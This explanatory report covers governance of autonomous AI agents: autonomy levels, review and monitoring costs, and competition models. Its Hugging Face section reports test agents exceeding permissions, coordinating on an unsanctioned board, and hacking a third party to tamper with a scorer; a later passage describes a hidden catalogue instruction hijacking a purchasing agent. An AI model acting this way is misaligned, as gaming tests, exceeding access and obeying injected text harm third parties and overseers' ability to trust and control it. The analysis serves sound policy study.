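# When highly autonomous AI systems need mandatory governance standards

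## What highly autonomous AI systems are and what governing them involves

A highly autonomous AI system plans and carries out many consequential actions without a person approving each one. It might order a factory's supplies, issue refunds to customers or rewrite the software behind a website. Most such systems in 2026 are AI agents, which are language models given a goal and access to tools such as a browser, a payment account or a code repository. Firms keep these systems safe and answerable through governance measures, which include human review, monitoring, access limits, testing, logging, audits and incident reporting. These measures take time and money, and a firm that skips them may be able to undercut one that does not, so legislators have to decide whether the law should require them.

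*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) distinguishes "copilots", which produce content on request, from "autopilots", which act on a user's behalf. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves nearly everything else open, including whether the agent may use any platform, when it must ask for consent, whether it may hand work to other agents, and who pays if it harms somebody. A human employee would settle most of these questions from custom and common sense, but with an agent, somebody has to settle them in advance or be available to settle them as they arise.

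### Autonomy as what a person still approves

Engineers graded automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles and notes that the levels of driving automation now serve as a basis for regulation. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level is named for the role left to the user.

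A hypothetical garden furniture maker illustrates the levels. Its AI purchasing agent can check stock, ask suppliers for quotes, place orders and pay invoices.

| What a person still approves | The user's role | The purchasing agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Operator (level 1) | The purchasing manager tells it to request one quote, and it requests that quote and stops |
| The plan, and any step the person cares to take over | Collaborator (level 2) | The manager and the agent draw up the month's orders together |
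| Points in the plan where the agent needs a preference or expertise | Consultant (level 3) | The agent plans and runs the month's buying, and asks which suppliers the manager prefers |
| Exceptions only | Approver (level 4) | The agent orders and pays by itself, but stops for large orders and new suppliers |
| Nothing | Observer (level 5) | The agent runs purchasing, and the manager can read the log or switch it off |

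Level 4 and 5 agents are clearly highly autonomous. A level 3 agent is too if it takes many consequential steps between consultations.

Autonomy concerns what a firm permits a system to do unsupervised, while capability concerns what the system can do well. A mediocre model can have much more autonomy than a brilliant one that drafts one email at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and set prices on its own, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them, and ended the month at a loss.

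Some scales combine capability with permission, which causes confusion about how far autonomy has advanced. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet Feng and colleagues place two existing research systems at their top level: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Under one scale in the compendium, a fully autonomous system must be able to perform *all* tasks without oversight, which would take enormous capability, whereas Feng and colleagues' top level requires only that the system act without anyone's approval. The permission-based definition is more useful to lawmakers because a firm chooses its system's permissions and an inspector can check them. Capability still matters because it determines how much damage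 a system can do with a given permission.

### Developers and deployers

The purchasing agent involves two kinds of firm. The developer builds the underlying model, and the deployer, here the furniture maker, adapts that model or uses it in a product or process. The EU's AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, instead distinguishes three roles, which are the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses that system. "Deployer" in the broader sense used above covers the last two.

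The division matters because neither firm has all the relevant information. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model misbehaved in tests, while the furniture maker knows which bank account the agent can draw on and which suppliers have cheated it before. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen this information gap. A developer can also run agents internally, without a customer, as OpenAI did in the incident described below.

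### The governance measures, one by one

Testing comes first. The developer tests the model for general faults, such as a tendency to cheat when a task is hard. Then, before the agent deals with real suppliers, the furniture maker's engineers run it on last year's orders and include a few forged invoices to see whether it pays them. This keeps an agent with a known fault out of service. But an agent that passes in one setting may still fail in another. Anthropic's vending agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices after the company improved the model and the oversight tools. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

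The furniture maker also sets access limits before launch. Its IT department gives the agent a payment account with a daily spending cap and a list of approved suppliers, but no access to payroll. These limits apply even when nobody is monitoring the agent. If a dishonest supplier persuades the agent to accept a bad deal, the spending cap limits the loss.

Human review requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. If the agent prepares an order above the spending ceiling, no money is spent until the purchasing manager agrees. Review can catch a single large mistake, such as an order for four thousand table legs when the factory needed four hundred. But a manager who faces two hundred requests a day is likely to get bored and start approving them all. Feng and colleagues list such "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for level 4 agents.

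Monitoring covers the actions that nobody reviews. A member of staff, or more often a second program, watches the agent and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Forty small orders to one new supplier, each just under the spending limit, would pass every individual check but should still prompt someone to investigate. Some monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. An alarm does little good unless someone with the authority to stop the agent is available to respond. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring can keep up with the speed and scale at which agents work.

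The system logs each instruction, action and approval. Logging doesn't prevent a loss, but when money goes missing, the furniture maker can use the log to establish whether the agent, the manager or a supplier was at fault. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

An audit checks afterwards whether a firm's controls work. In a third-party audit, an auditor independent of the firm samples the logs, tries to get a forged invoice past the controls, and asks the manager what she actually looks at before giving approval. Audits catch firms whose controls are documented but not followed. An embedded evaluator does similar work from inside an AI company, with access much like an employee's.

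Finally, governance involves incident reporting. If the agent pays a fraudster, the furniture maker tells the developer, any supplier who lost money and, where the law requires it, a regulator. The report comes too late to prevent that loss, but it may help other companies that use the same model avoid a similar one.

Stricter measures make sense at higher levels of autonomy, and they also cost more there, in staff time and in delay.

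### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The most serious failure of such measures on record happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2026. The company was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents had no permission to use the internet or confer with one another, but they did both. Then, without any human directing them to, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

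Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. In their chains of thought, they most often said they joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. According to OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answers they needed and had misjudged what the scorer checked, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised the activity as wrong and declined to take part.

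The damage was modest compared with what the agents could have reached. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models or applications. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says that its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

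OpenAI traced the attack partly to the models and partly to its own controls. The models had learned to cheat in increasingly elaborate ways, rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and picked up goals from one another. OpenAI had not applied its public products' safeguards to these tests or run its chain-of-thought monitors on them. One internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant.

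OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a measure the company already had in some form could have prevented the incident. The claim deserves some caution because OpenAI made it after the event, about a newer version of the system, and had used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitor's recall.

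The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, could not settle the matter. Three of them worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's full report (2026). They took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning over one week in July, but not whether the safeguards worked or whether the planned remedies would work. METR has since called for broader inquiries. According to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it and test the proposed fixes, which could take weeks or months.

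California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, 27 of which it had disclosed publicly. The company itself reported these incidents, as IBTimes UK points out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging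 Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may well be true, but it is little reason to expect the problem to resolve itself.

### How autonomous deployed systems are at the end of 2026

Most firms use agents in conditions very different from OpenAI's test environment. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) gives the best recent picture of these firms. It reports a survey of 1,754 senior leaders at large organisations that already use agents, conducted in July and August and published in December. About 41% of the organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents can initiate financial transactions at 21% of them and sign and execute contracts at 19%.

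Other surveys give much higher or lower figures, largely because their questions differ. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers 3,600 managers, more than half of whom say their teams' AI can act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. That question covers older process automation as well as agents. PYMNTS reports from a November study that 89% of large American companies use agents, but only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a fall among organisations with autonomous agents. The share that lets them make some changes to live software without human review, or plans to within a year, dropped from 75% in July to 56% in August, though a one-month change in a survey is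 weak evidence of a trend. These figures suggest that level 4 autonomy within a bounded task is now ordinary at large firms, while level 5 autonomy across a whole business remains rare.

Controls have not kept pace. In EY's survey, 65% of organisations say they can halt an agent immediately, 52% say they monitor most or all of their agents live, and 6% say they can monitor, detect errors and recover from them across most or all of their agents. In the past year, 99% had an agent problem or near miss, but that includes errors blocked in time, and EY did not measure severity. The answers are self-reported, and EY sells consulting and assurance services. But executives have little reason to understate their controls, so the 6% is more likely too high than too low.

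Four things could make a firm pay for the controls it lacks, and keep paying even if a rival does not. Reputation works if customers, staff and investors can recognize careful firms and prefer them. Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, and insurance turns that risk into a premium that good controls might lower. An industry agreement commits rivals to maintaining the same controls. The law can impose a mandatory standard, which is a level of governance that every covered firm must meet or face a penalty.

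## What governance measures cost as autonomy rises

The more governance costs, the more a firm gains by skipping it. Some costs are fixed. The furniture maker must test its purchasing agent, document the controls and pay an auditor whether the agent places a hundred orders a year or a million. Human review costs money every time the agent acts. Delay costs money too, although no one bills the firm for it. An order that takes the purchasing manager three minutes to check may sit in her queue for four hours, and by then the supplier may have sold the oak to someone else.

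### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

Autonomy makes testing more expensive because an agent that plans its own steps can go wrong in ways nobody can list beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing multi-step behaviour costs so much more than testing single answers that most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage, but they do not estimate the cost.

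A large firm can spread the costs of testing, documentation and audits over more actions. If these come to $100,000 a year, a firm whose agent takes a million actions a year pays ten cents for each, while a firm whose agent takes ten thousand pays $10. Small firms also bore most of the burden of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, according to the studies reviewed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). Frey and Presidente found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Demirer and colleagues found that firms stored 26% less data, but that their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. These measured effects of a real law are useful, but the GDPR mainly governs how firms handle data, so a legislator can learn little from them about the cost of having people check an agent's work.

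The EU's AI Act will not yield measured costs of that kind for some time. As Gardhouse and colleagues report, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the system, so any figure for those duties in 2026 is a forecast. The Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but does not clearly require deployers to carry out the oversight that the provider specifies. Forecasters therefore also have to guess how much review deployers will do, which may well be the largest cost.

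Audit fees are hard to compare because audits differ so much in scope. The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI included six days on site, which gives some idea of the labour involved, but it was unpaid and so doesn't indicate a market price. An audit of controls would also have to examine whether the safeguards worked.

Some measures recover part of their cost by improving the agent's work. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a written procedure to follow while it prepared simulated requests for an insurer to approve treatment. It completed 10 of 25 tasks with the procedure and 6 without it. With only one trial per task, the gain could be luck, and the same procedure made some other models worse at other healthcare tasks. Still, a written procedure costs very little per action, while human review costs much more.

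### Why review gets more expensive

An agent is valuable largely because it acts without waiting for people. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can therefore undermine what the deployer is paying for.

Programmers have felt this most, since they were the first to use agents heavily. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked permission by default before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. The company responded with "auto mode", in which a second program, called a classifier, sorts actions into safe and dangerous and grants or refuses permission in the user's place. An engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks in when he needs to, but he goes back to approving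 steps himself when the work affects other teams.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and keen programmers probably adopt new features sooner, so the true effect of dropping manual approval may be much smaller, though it is unlikely to be zero.

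Staff time also limits review. If the furniture maker's agent sends the purchasing manager two hundred orders a day and each takes three minutes to check, she needs ten hours a day to check them all. If the agent's workload grows tenfold, checking takes a hundred hours a day, which is work for about thirteen full-time reviewers. The company can hire them, let the manager skim, or stop reviewing some of the orders.

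### How much review is worth buying

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for this choice:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, from 0 to 1, and T(a) is the expected cost per action. The cost of one review is *c*, which should include the delay as well as the reviewer's wages. The expected harm from one unreviewed action is *h*, and β measures how far mistakes spread when other unreviewed actions build on them.

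Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate how mistakes spread with a purchasing agent like the furniture maker's. A supplier hides an instruction in its online catalogue for any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

If *h* is at least as large as *c*, the firm should review everything. If *h* is smaller and mistakes do not spread, it should review nothing. If *h* is smaller and mistakes do spread, the cheapest policy leaves a share *a* = (c − h)/(2βh) of actions unreviewed, or all of them if the formula gives a number above 1. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.8c, the best *a* is about 0.08, so the firm reviews 92% of actions. This lowers the expected cost per action only slightly, from c with full review to 0.99c, while reviewing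 nothing would raise it to 2c.

Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual rather than estimated, and say nobody has measured *h* or β in a working deployment. This lack of measurement matters because small changes in the inputs can shift the best *a* considerably. For an agent whose harm per action is "a third" of the review cost, they give a best *a* of 0.78, but that result fits a harm of 0.3c, while an exact third gives 0.67.

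The formula is most useful when a firm does not pay for all the harm its agent causes. Economists call the unpaid part, which falls on others, external harm. Suppose the true harm is still 0.8c per unreviewed action, but the firm bears only half of it because the rest falls on people who cannot make it pay. The firm then acts as if h were 0.4c and leaves half its agent's actions unreviewed. If it bears only a tenth, it acts as if h were 0.08c and reviews nothing.

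| Share of the harm the firm bears | Share of actions it leaves unreviewed | Cost to the firm per action | External harm per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.08 | 0.99c | 0 | 0.99c |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.85c | 0.35c | 1.20c |
| A tenth | 1.00 | 0.20c | 1.80c | 2.00c |

With these numbers, the firm does no review at all once it bears less than about 31% of the harm. Even managers who are not reckless and know exactly what their agent does to other people can correctly conclude that review loses the company money.

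Access limits can prevent some of the same harm as human review at much lower cost. If the furniture maker lowers the most its agent can spend on an order from $500 to $100, and harm falls in proportion, *h* drops from 0.8c to 0.16c. The total cost of reviewing nothing is then 0.4c per action, less than half the cost of the best policy under the old limit. The agent could get round the cap by splitting one large order into five small ones, so the company would also need a daily limit, which is cheap too. A law that required human approval for every action would push firms towards the expensive measure when a cheaper one might protect people better.

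A legislator may also encounter a rule of thumb that caps such spending at about 37% of the expected loss. It comes from Gordon and Loeb's (2002) work on information security. Darapaneni and colleagues apply it to the control of agents, but their own formula contradicts it. When h = 0.8c, the expected loss without review is 2c, and the best policy spends 0.92c on review, or 46% of that loss. The results differ because Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar buys much less protection than the last, whereas Darapaneni and colleagues assume that every review works perfectly. The 37% rule is a poor ceiling for a mandate in any case, because a firm that applies it will normally count only its own losses.

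### What human reviewers catch

Human reviewers may miss most dangerous commands. In an Anthropic test reported by the blog Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over the session.

If mistakes do not spread, a perfect reviewer is worth paying whenever the harm from an action exceeds the cost of a review. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the harm must exceed about seven times that cost, and if the reviewer catches 5%, it must exceed twenty times.

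Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier outperforms its customers. A catch rate alone is also not enough for the comparison, because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and still be useless. But the pattern among the human testers fits what happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts.

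A 97% approval rate for commands does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read requests when the content merits it. A firm might therefore get more from one careful review of a plan than from fifty quick approvals of its steps, and at lower cost.

The Decoder, reporting on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, says that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users may be shifting from approving each step to watching for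 problems, which is sensible if they can recognize them.

In a position paper published in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs practical skill in the task, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and the habit of questioning it. People develop all three by doing the work, so they get less practice once the agent takes over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the same point about industrial automation in 1983, arguing that the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem can reinforce itself if developers train agents on users' approvals, because tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

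Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, often faster than anyone can follow. Better explanations may not help reviewers either, since people seldom read them closely and the explanations can be wrong. They also say that nobody has demonstrated agents trained well enough to make oversight unnecessary.

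The evidence for this argument is uneven. Reviewers' attention clearly drops within a session, as Anthropic's test suggests. The claim that months of using agents erode a reviewer's skill rests more on research into other kinds of automation, self-reports, and early studies of AI use, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing essays is quite different from supervising a purchasing agent, but the mechanism is still plausible, and a firm that plans to rely on the same reviewers for years should take it seriously.

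The remedies also cost money. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, second reviewers for consequential actions, and errors planted in the agent's output to test whether the reviewer notices. Each uses staff time and so raises *c*. Adopting them puts a firm at a larger cost disadvantage, but without them its reviewers may approve actions with little real scrutiny.

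Automated review could ease this problem because it lowers *c* instead. The firm that bears a tenth of the harm reviews nothing when humans do the reviewing, but it would find it worthwhile to check about nine actions in ten if a classifier could check each action for a tenth of the price. That price is invented, but cheaper review should lead firms to review more. Even so, a low cost does not guarantee that firms will use it. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors in July 2026 but had not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

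### When better AI makes control more expensive

So far the harm per action has stayed fixed. In practice, firms tend to give a more capable agent more to do, and more access with which to do it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm in this position. It chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, *d*, so as to maximise its profit:

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d

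The first two terms are the benefit of deployment, which rises with the AI's capability, θ, and the firm's readiness to use it, μ. Each extension of deployment is harder to manage than the last. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance that an attacker gets in, which grows with deployment, α, and shrinks with security spending, d. The damage from a successful attack is λαθ, where λ is how costly breaches are for this firm, given its existing controls. Capability appears in the damage term because Choi assumes that firms give better AI wider access to data and more power to act before they learn to contain it.

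Once breaches are costly enough to be worth defending against (λθ above 1), the firm's best deployment is α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). Greater capability (θ) raises both the first term and the security burden, 2√(λθ). If λ is above 1 and θ is below λ, the burden grows faster than the benefit, so the firm deploys a more capable AI less. Choi illustrates this by industry, scaling λ from IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach, which were $3.48 million in retail and $9.77 million in healthcare.

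| Capability (θ) | Retail: deployment | Retail: security spending per unit deployed | Healthcare: deployment | Healthcare: security spending per unit deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 2.16 |

The security columns show why governance can take up a growing share of an AI budget even as the technology improves. A healthcare firm in this example may also keep an older model because upgrading would reduce its profits. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers are not estimates of what any hospital does.

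A firm can escape the trap by reducing λ, which it can do by separating its data into compartments, giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, and limiting how far a breach can spread. When λ is below 1, better AI always leads to wider deployment. This is a good answer to the complaint that governance only holds firms back, although such controls take years to rebuild and Choi treats λ as fixed in the short run.

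Harm to outsiders creates the same problem here as in the review formula. Suppose a breach at a financial firm costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm. With Choi's figures for that industry and a capability of 2, the firm deploys 1.84 units of AI. A regulator who could only limit deployment would set the limit at 0.26 units. One who could also require the right level of security would allow 0.53, about twice as much. On these assumptions, the public keeps more of the benefit of AI when the regulator requires security controls than when it only limits deployment.

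Choi acknowledges several limits of the model. It covers a single period, so the firm cannot invest now in controls that bring benefits later. The attacker does not respond to what the firm does, and the AI does not help with defence, which may make the burden look heavier than it is. The effect depends largely on the assumption that greater capability brings wider access, and it disappears if a firm can upgrade its agent without widening the agent's access. Choi says that no existing dataset records how capability and access move together.

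The model also contains only one firm. Choi notes that competition might lead a firm to adopt a more capable system even when, without competitors, it would be better off with the old one.

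## Testing whether competition penalises the careful firm

Suppose two firms sell AI purchasing agents to manufacturers such as the furniture maker. Each earns $100 million a year before spending on governance. Governance measures cost a firm $20 million. A firm that skips them can charge less and release new features sooner, which lets it take $15 million of profit from a careful rival. Skipping also leads to scandals, and because buyers can't easily tell one firm's agents from the other's, each firm that skips costs both firms $12 million in lost trust. It also causes $60 million of harm to outsiders, for instance when its agents break into the computers of companies that never bought them.

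| Invented figures, $ millions a year | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit | External harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both govern | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| A skips, B governs | 103 | 53 | 60 |
| A governs, B skips | 53 | 103 | 60 |
| Both skip | 76 | 76 | 120 |

If its rival governs, a firm earns 80 by governing and 103 by skipping governance. If its rival skips, the firm earns 53 by governing and 76 by skipping. Skipping gains the firm 23 in both cases: it saves 20 in costs, gains 15 in the contest for customers, and loses 12 in trust. So both firms skip and earn 76 each, though each would earn 80 if both governed. This is the competitive deployment dilemma, a type of prisoner's dilemma.

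### A dilemma among firms, or plain external harm

Now suppose each firm that skips governance costs both firms only 5 in lost trust. The gain from skipping rises to 30, so both firms still skip. Each now earns 90, more than the 80 it would earn if both governed, so the firms no longer face a dilemma and only the public loses.

| Lost trust per firm that skips | Gain from skipping | Each firm's profit if both govern | Each firm's profit if both skip | What happens without a law |
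|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 80 | 90 | Both skip, and both are content |
| 12 | 23 | 80 | 76 | Both skip, and both regret it |
| 40 | −5 | 80 | 20 | Both govern |

With the other numbers fixed, the firms face a dilemma when lost trust is between 10 and 35. Below 10, each firm saves more by skipping governance (20) than the two firms together destroy in trust. Above 35, neither firm gains by skipping it.

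A mandatory standard would prevent the external harm in either of the first two rows, but the firms would react differently in each. When lost trust is 12, a rule that binds both firms raises each one's profit by 4, so both should welcome it. (Each would gain another 23 if it alone were exempt.) When lost trust is 5, the same rule costs each firm 10, so both should lobby against it. They would also refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, whereas firms in a dilemma would sign one if they could make it binding.

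*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post about rivals racing towards superintelligence, uses the term "Deadlock" for the case where both sides prefer racing together to pausing together. This can happen if the risk of catastrophe is very low and the gain from victory is larger than the loss from defeat.

A dilemma among firms is a weak reason for a law by itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a price war is also a collective action problem, in which all the firms would do better by cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Customers benefit from price wars, and competition law stops firms from agreeing to end them. In the two-firm example, the 60 of external harm per firm justifies a mandate much more than the 4 of extra profit does. If the external harm were only 6 and lost trust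 were 5, a mandate would cost each firm 10 to spare other people 6, and legislators should leave the firms alone.

This also makes a company's request for regulation hard to interpret. The company may be stuck in a dilemma, or it may want rules that hurt its rivals more. Aditya Sinha, in a September 2026 column for The New Indian Express, recalls the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Sinha writes that a law requiring a certificate for each new capability would freeze the ranking of firms as it stood when the law passed. He also sees a problem with explaining Anthropic's call for rules this way. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March, and firms don't usually capture a government that is punishing them.

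Sinha's argument about the attack on Hugging Face is stronger. Because the agents attacked a third party, "no customer's choice prices it", which undercuts two chief executives' argument that customers abandon misaligned agents. OpenAI may have lost some trust over the attack, but that loss need not be related to the damage, so a legislator has to estimate the two separately.

### When the careful firm wins without a law

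Governance can survive competition if lost trust exceeds 35, or if governing attracts enough customers. Suppose buyers prefer the careful firm so strongly that it takes 10 of profit from a rival that skips governance, instead of losing 15 to it. With lost trust back at 12, a firm that skips alone earns 78, less than the 80 it would earn by governing. Governing is the more profitable choice if the careful firm takes more than 8 from its rival. The firms would then govern without a mandate, and imposing one would add paperwork.

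*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a market in which customers choose between an AI agent that seeks their approval and one that tries to minimise harm. The harm-minimising agent is less convenient because it asks questions and sometimes refuses. It can still take over the market if customers recognise afterwards when an agent has failed them and tell one another. But it must reach a critical share of customers before the community's resources run out. Below that share, customers drift back to the approval-seeking agent.

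Even if the careful agent takes the whole market, the public may not be protected, because the agent minimises only the harms its designers chose to count, and customers no longer leave it once it dominates. The model also favours the careful product by assuming that the people who suffer harm live among the customers and talk to them. If a stranger's purchasing agent attacks a company's servers, the company may not know any of that agent's customers.

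Some managers will also govern at a loss because they don't want to hurt people. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, assume that firms seek only profit so they can analyse a bad case, but they say this isn't a plausible description of firms. In the two-firm example, managers would have to care enough to give up 23 a year. Firms that compete for many years may also have a reputation to protect, which a single year's profits don't reflect.

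### How many rivals there are and what they know

Adding firms to an industry can create a dilemma. Suppose skipping governance saves a firm 20 but costs every firm, including itself, 5 in lost trust. If all five firms in an industry skip, each saves 20 but loses 25, so they would all be better off governing. Yet each firm still gains by skipping, whatever the others do. With only two firms, each would lose just 10, so both would be better off skipping. This depends on buyers blaming the whole industry for one firm's scandal.

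*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

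When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster without any benefit. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. Below full safety, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

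Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities increases the danger here because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (*e*). Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team rarely beats four others.

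Armstrong and colleagues' result about information concerns capabilities, so it is a reason for care in publishing exactly how far ahead each laboratory is. Audits of safety measures need not be kept secret on this account, because the teams in the model already predict one another's safety choices correctly.

### How soon the prize arrives

Most deployers compete for next year's sales, while some developers think they are competing for control of an industry. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows why this difference matters, using a model in which developers race over a series of rounds towards supremacy in some field of AI. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy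 earns more.

If supremacy is close, the final prize is much larger than ordinary revenue. If two safe developers each earn 1, two unsafe developers each earn *s*(1 − *p*) on average, because they finish *s* times as fast but lose everything with probability *p*. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, so it earns 2*s*(1 − *p*) on average, while the safe one gets almost nothing. Developers are better off if they are all safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe conduct spreads only if it earns more than unsafe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

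If skipping safety makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without a law. Between 33% and 78%, they face a dilemma, and regulation helps them. Han and colleagues call the range below 33% the innovation zone, and conclude that forcing developers to be safe there would do harm. With more than two teams, the dilemma covers more of the range, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

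If supremacy is far off, ordinary revenue matters more than the prize for reaching it, and developers' behaviour depends on the chance that someone detects unsafe work. Too much monitoring can then reduce their earnings. Using Han and colleagues' figures for costs and revenue, and assuming a 10% risk of a setback and a 50% chance of detection each round, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe ones would each earn 1.35. Safe conduct still spreads, and Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in such cases.

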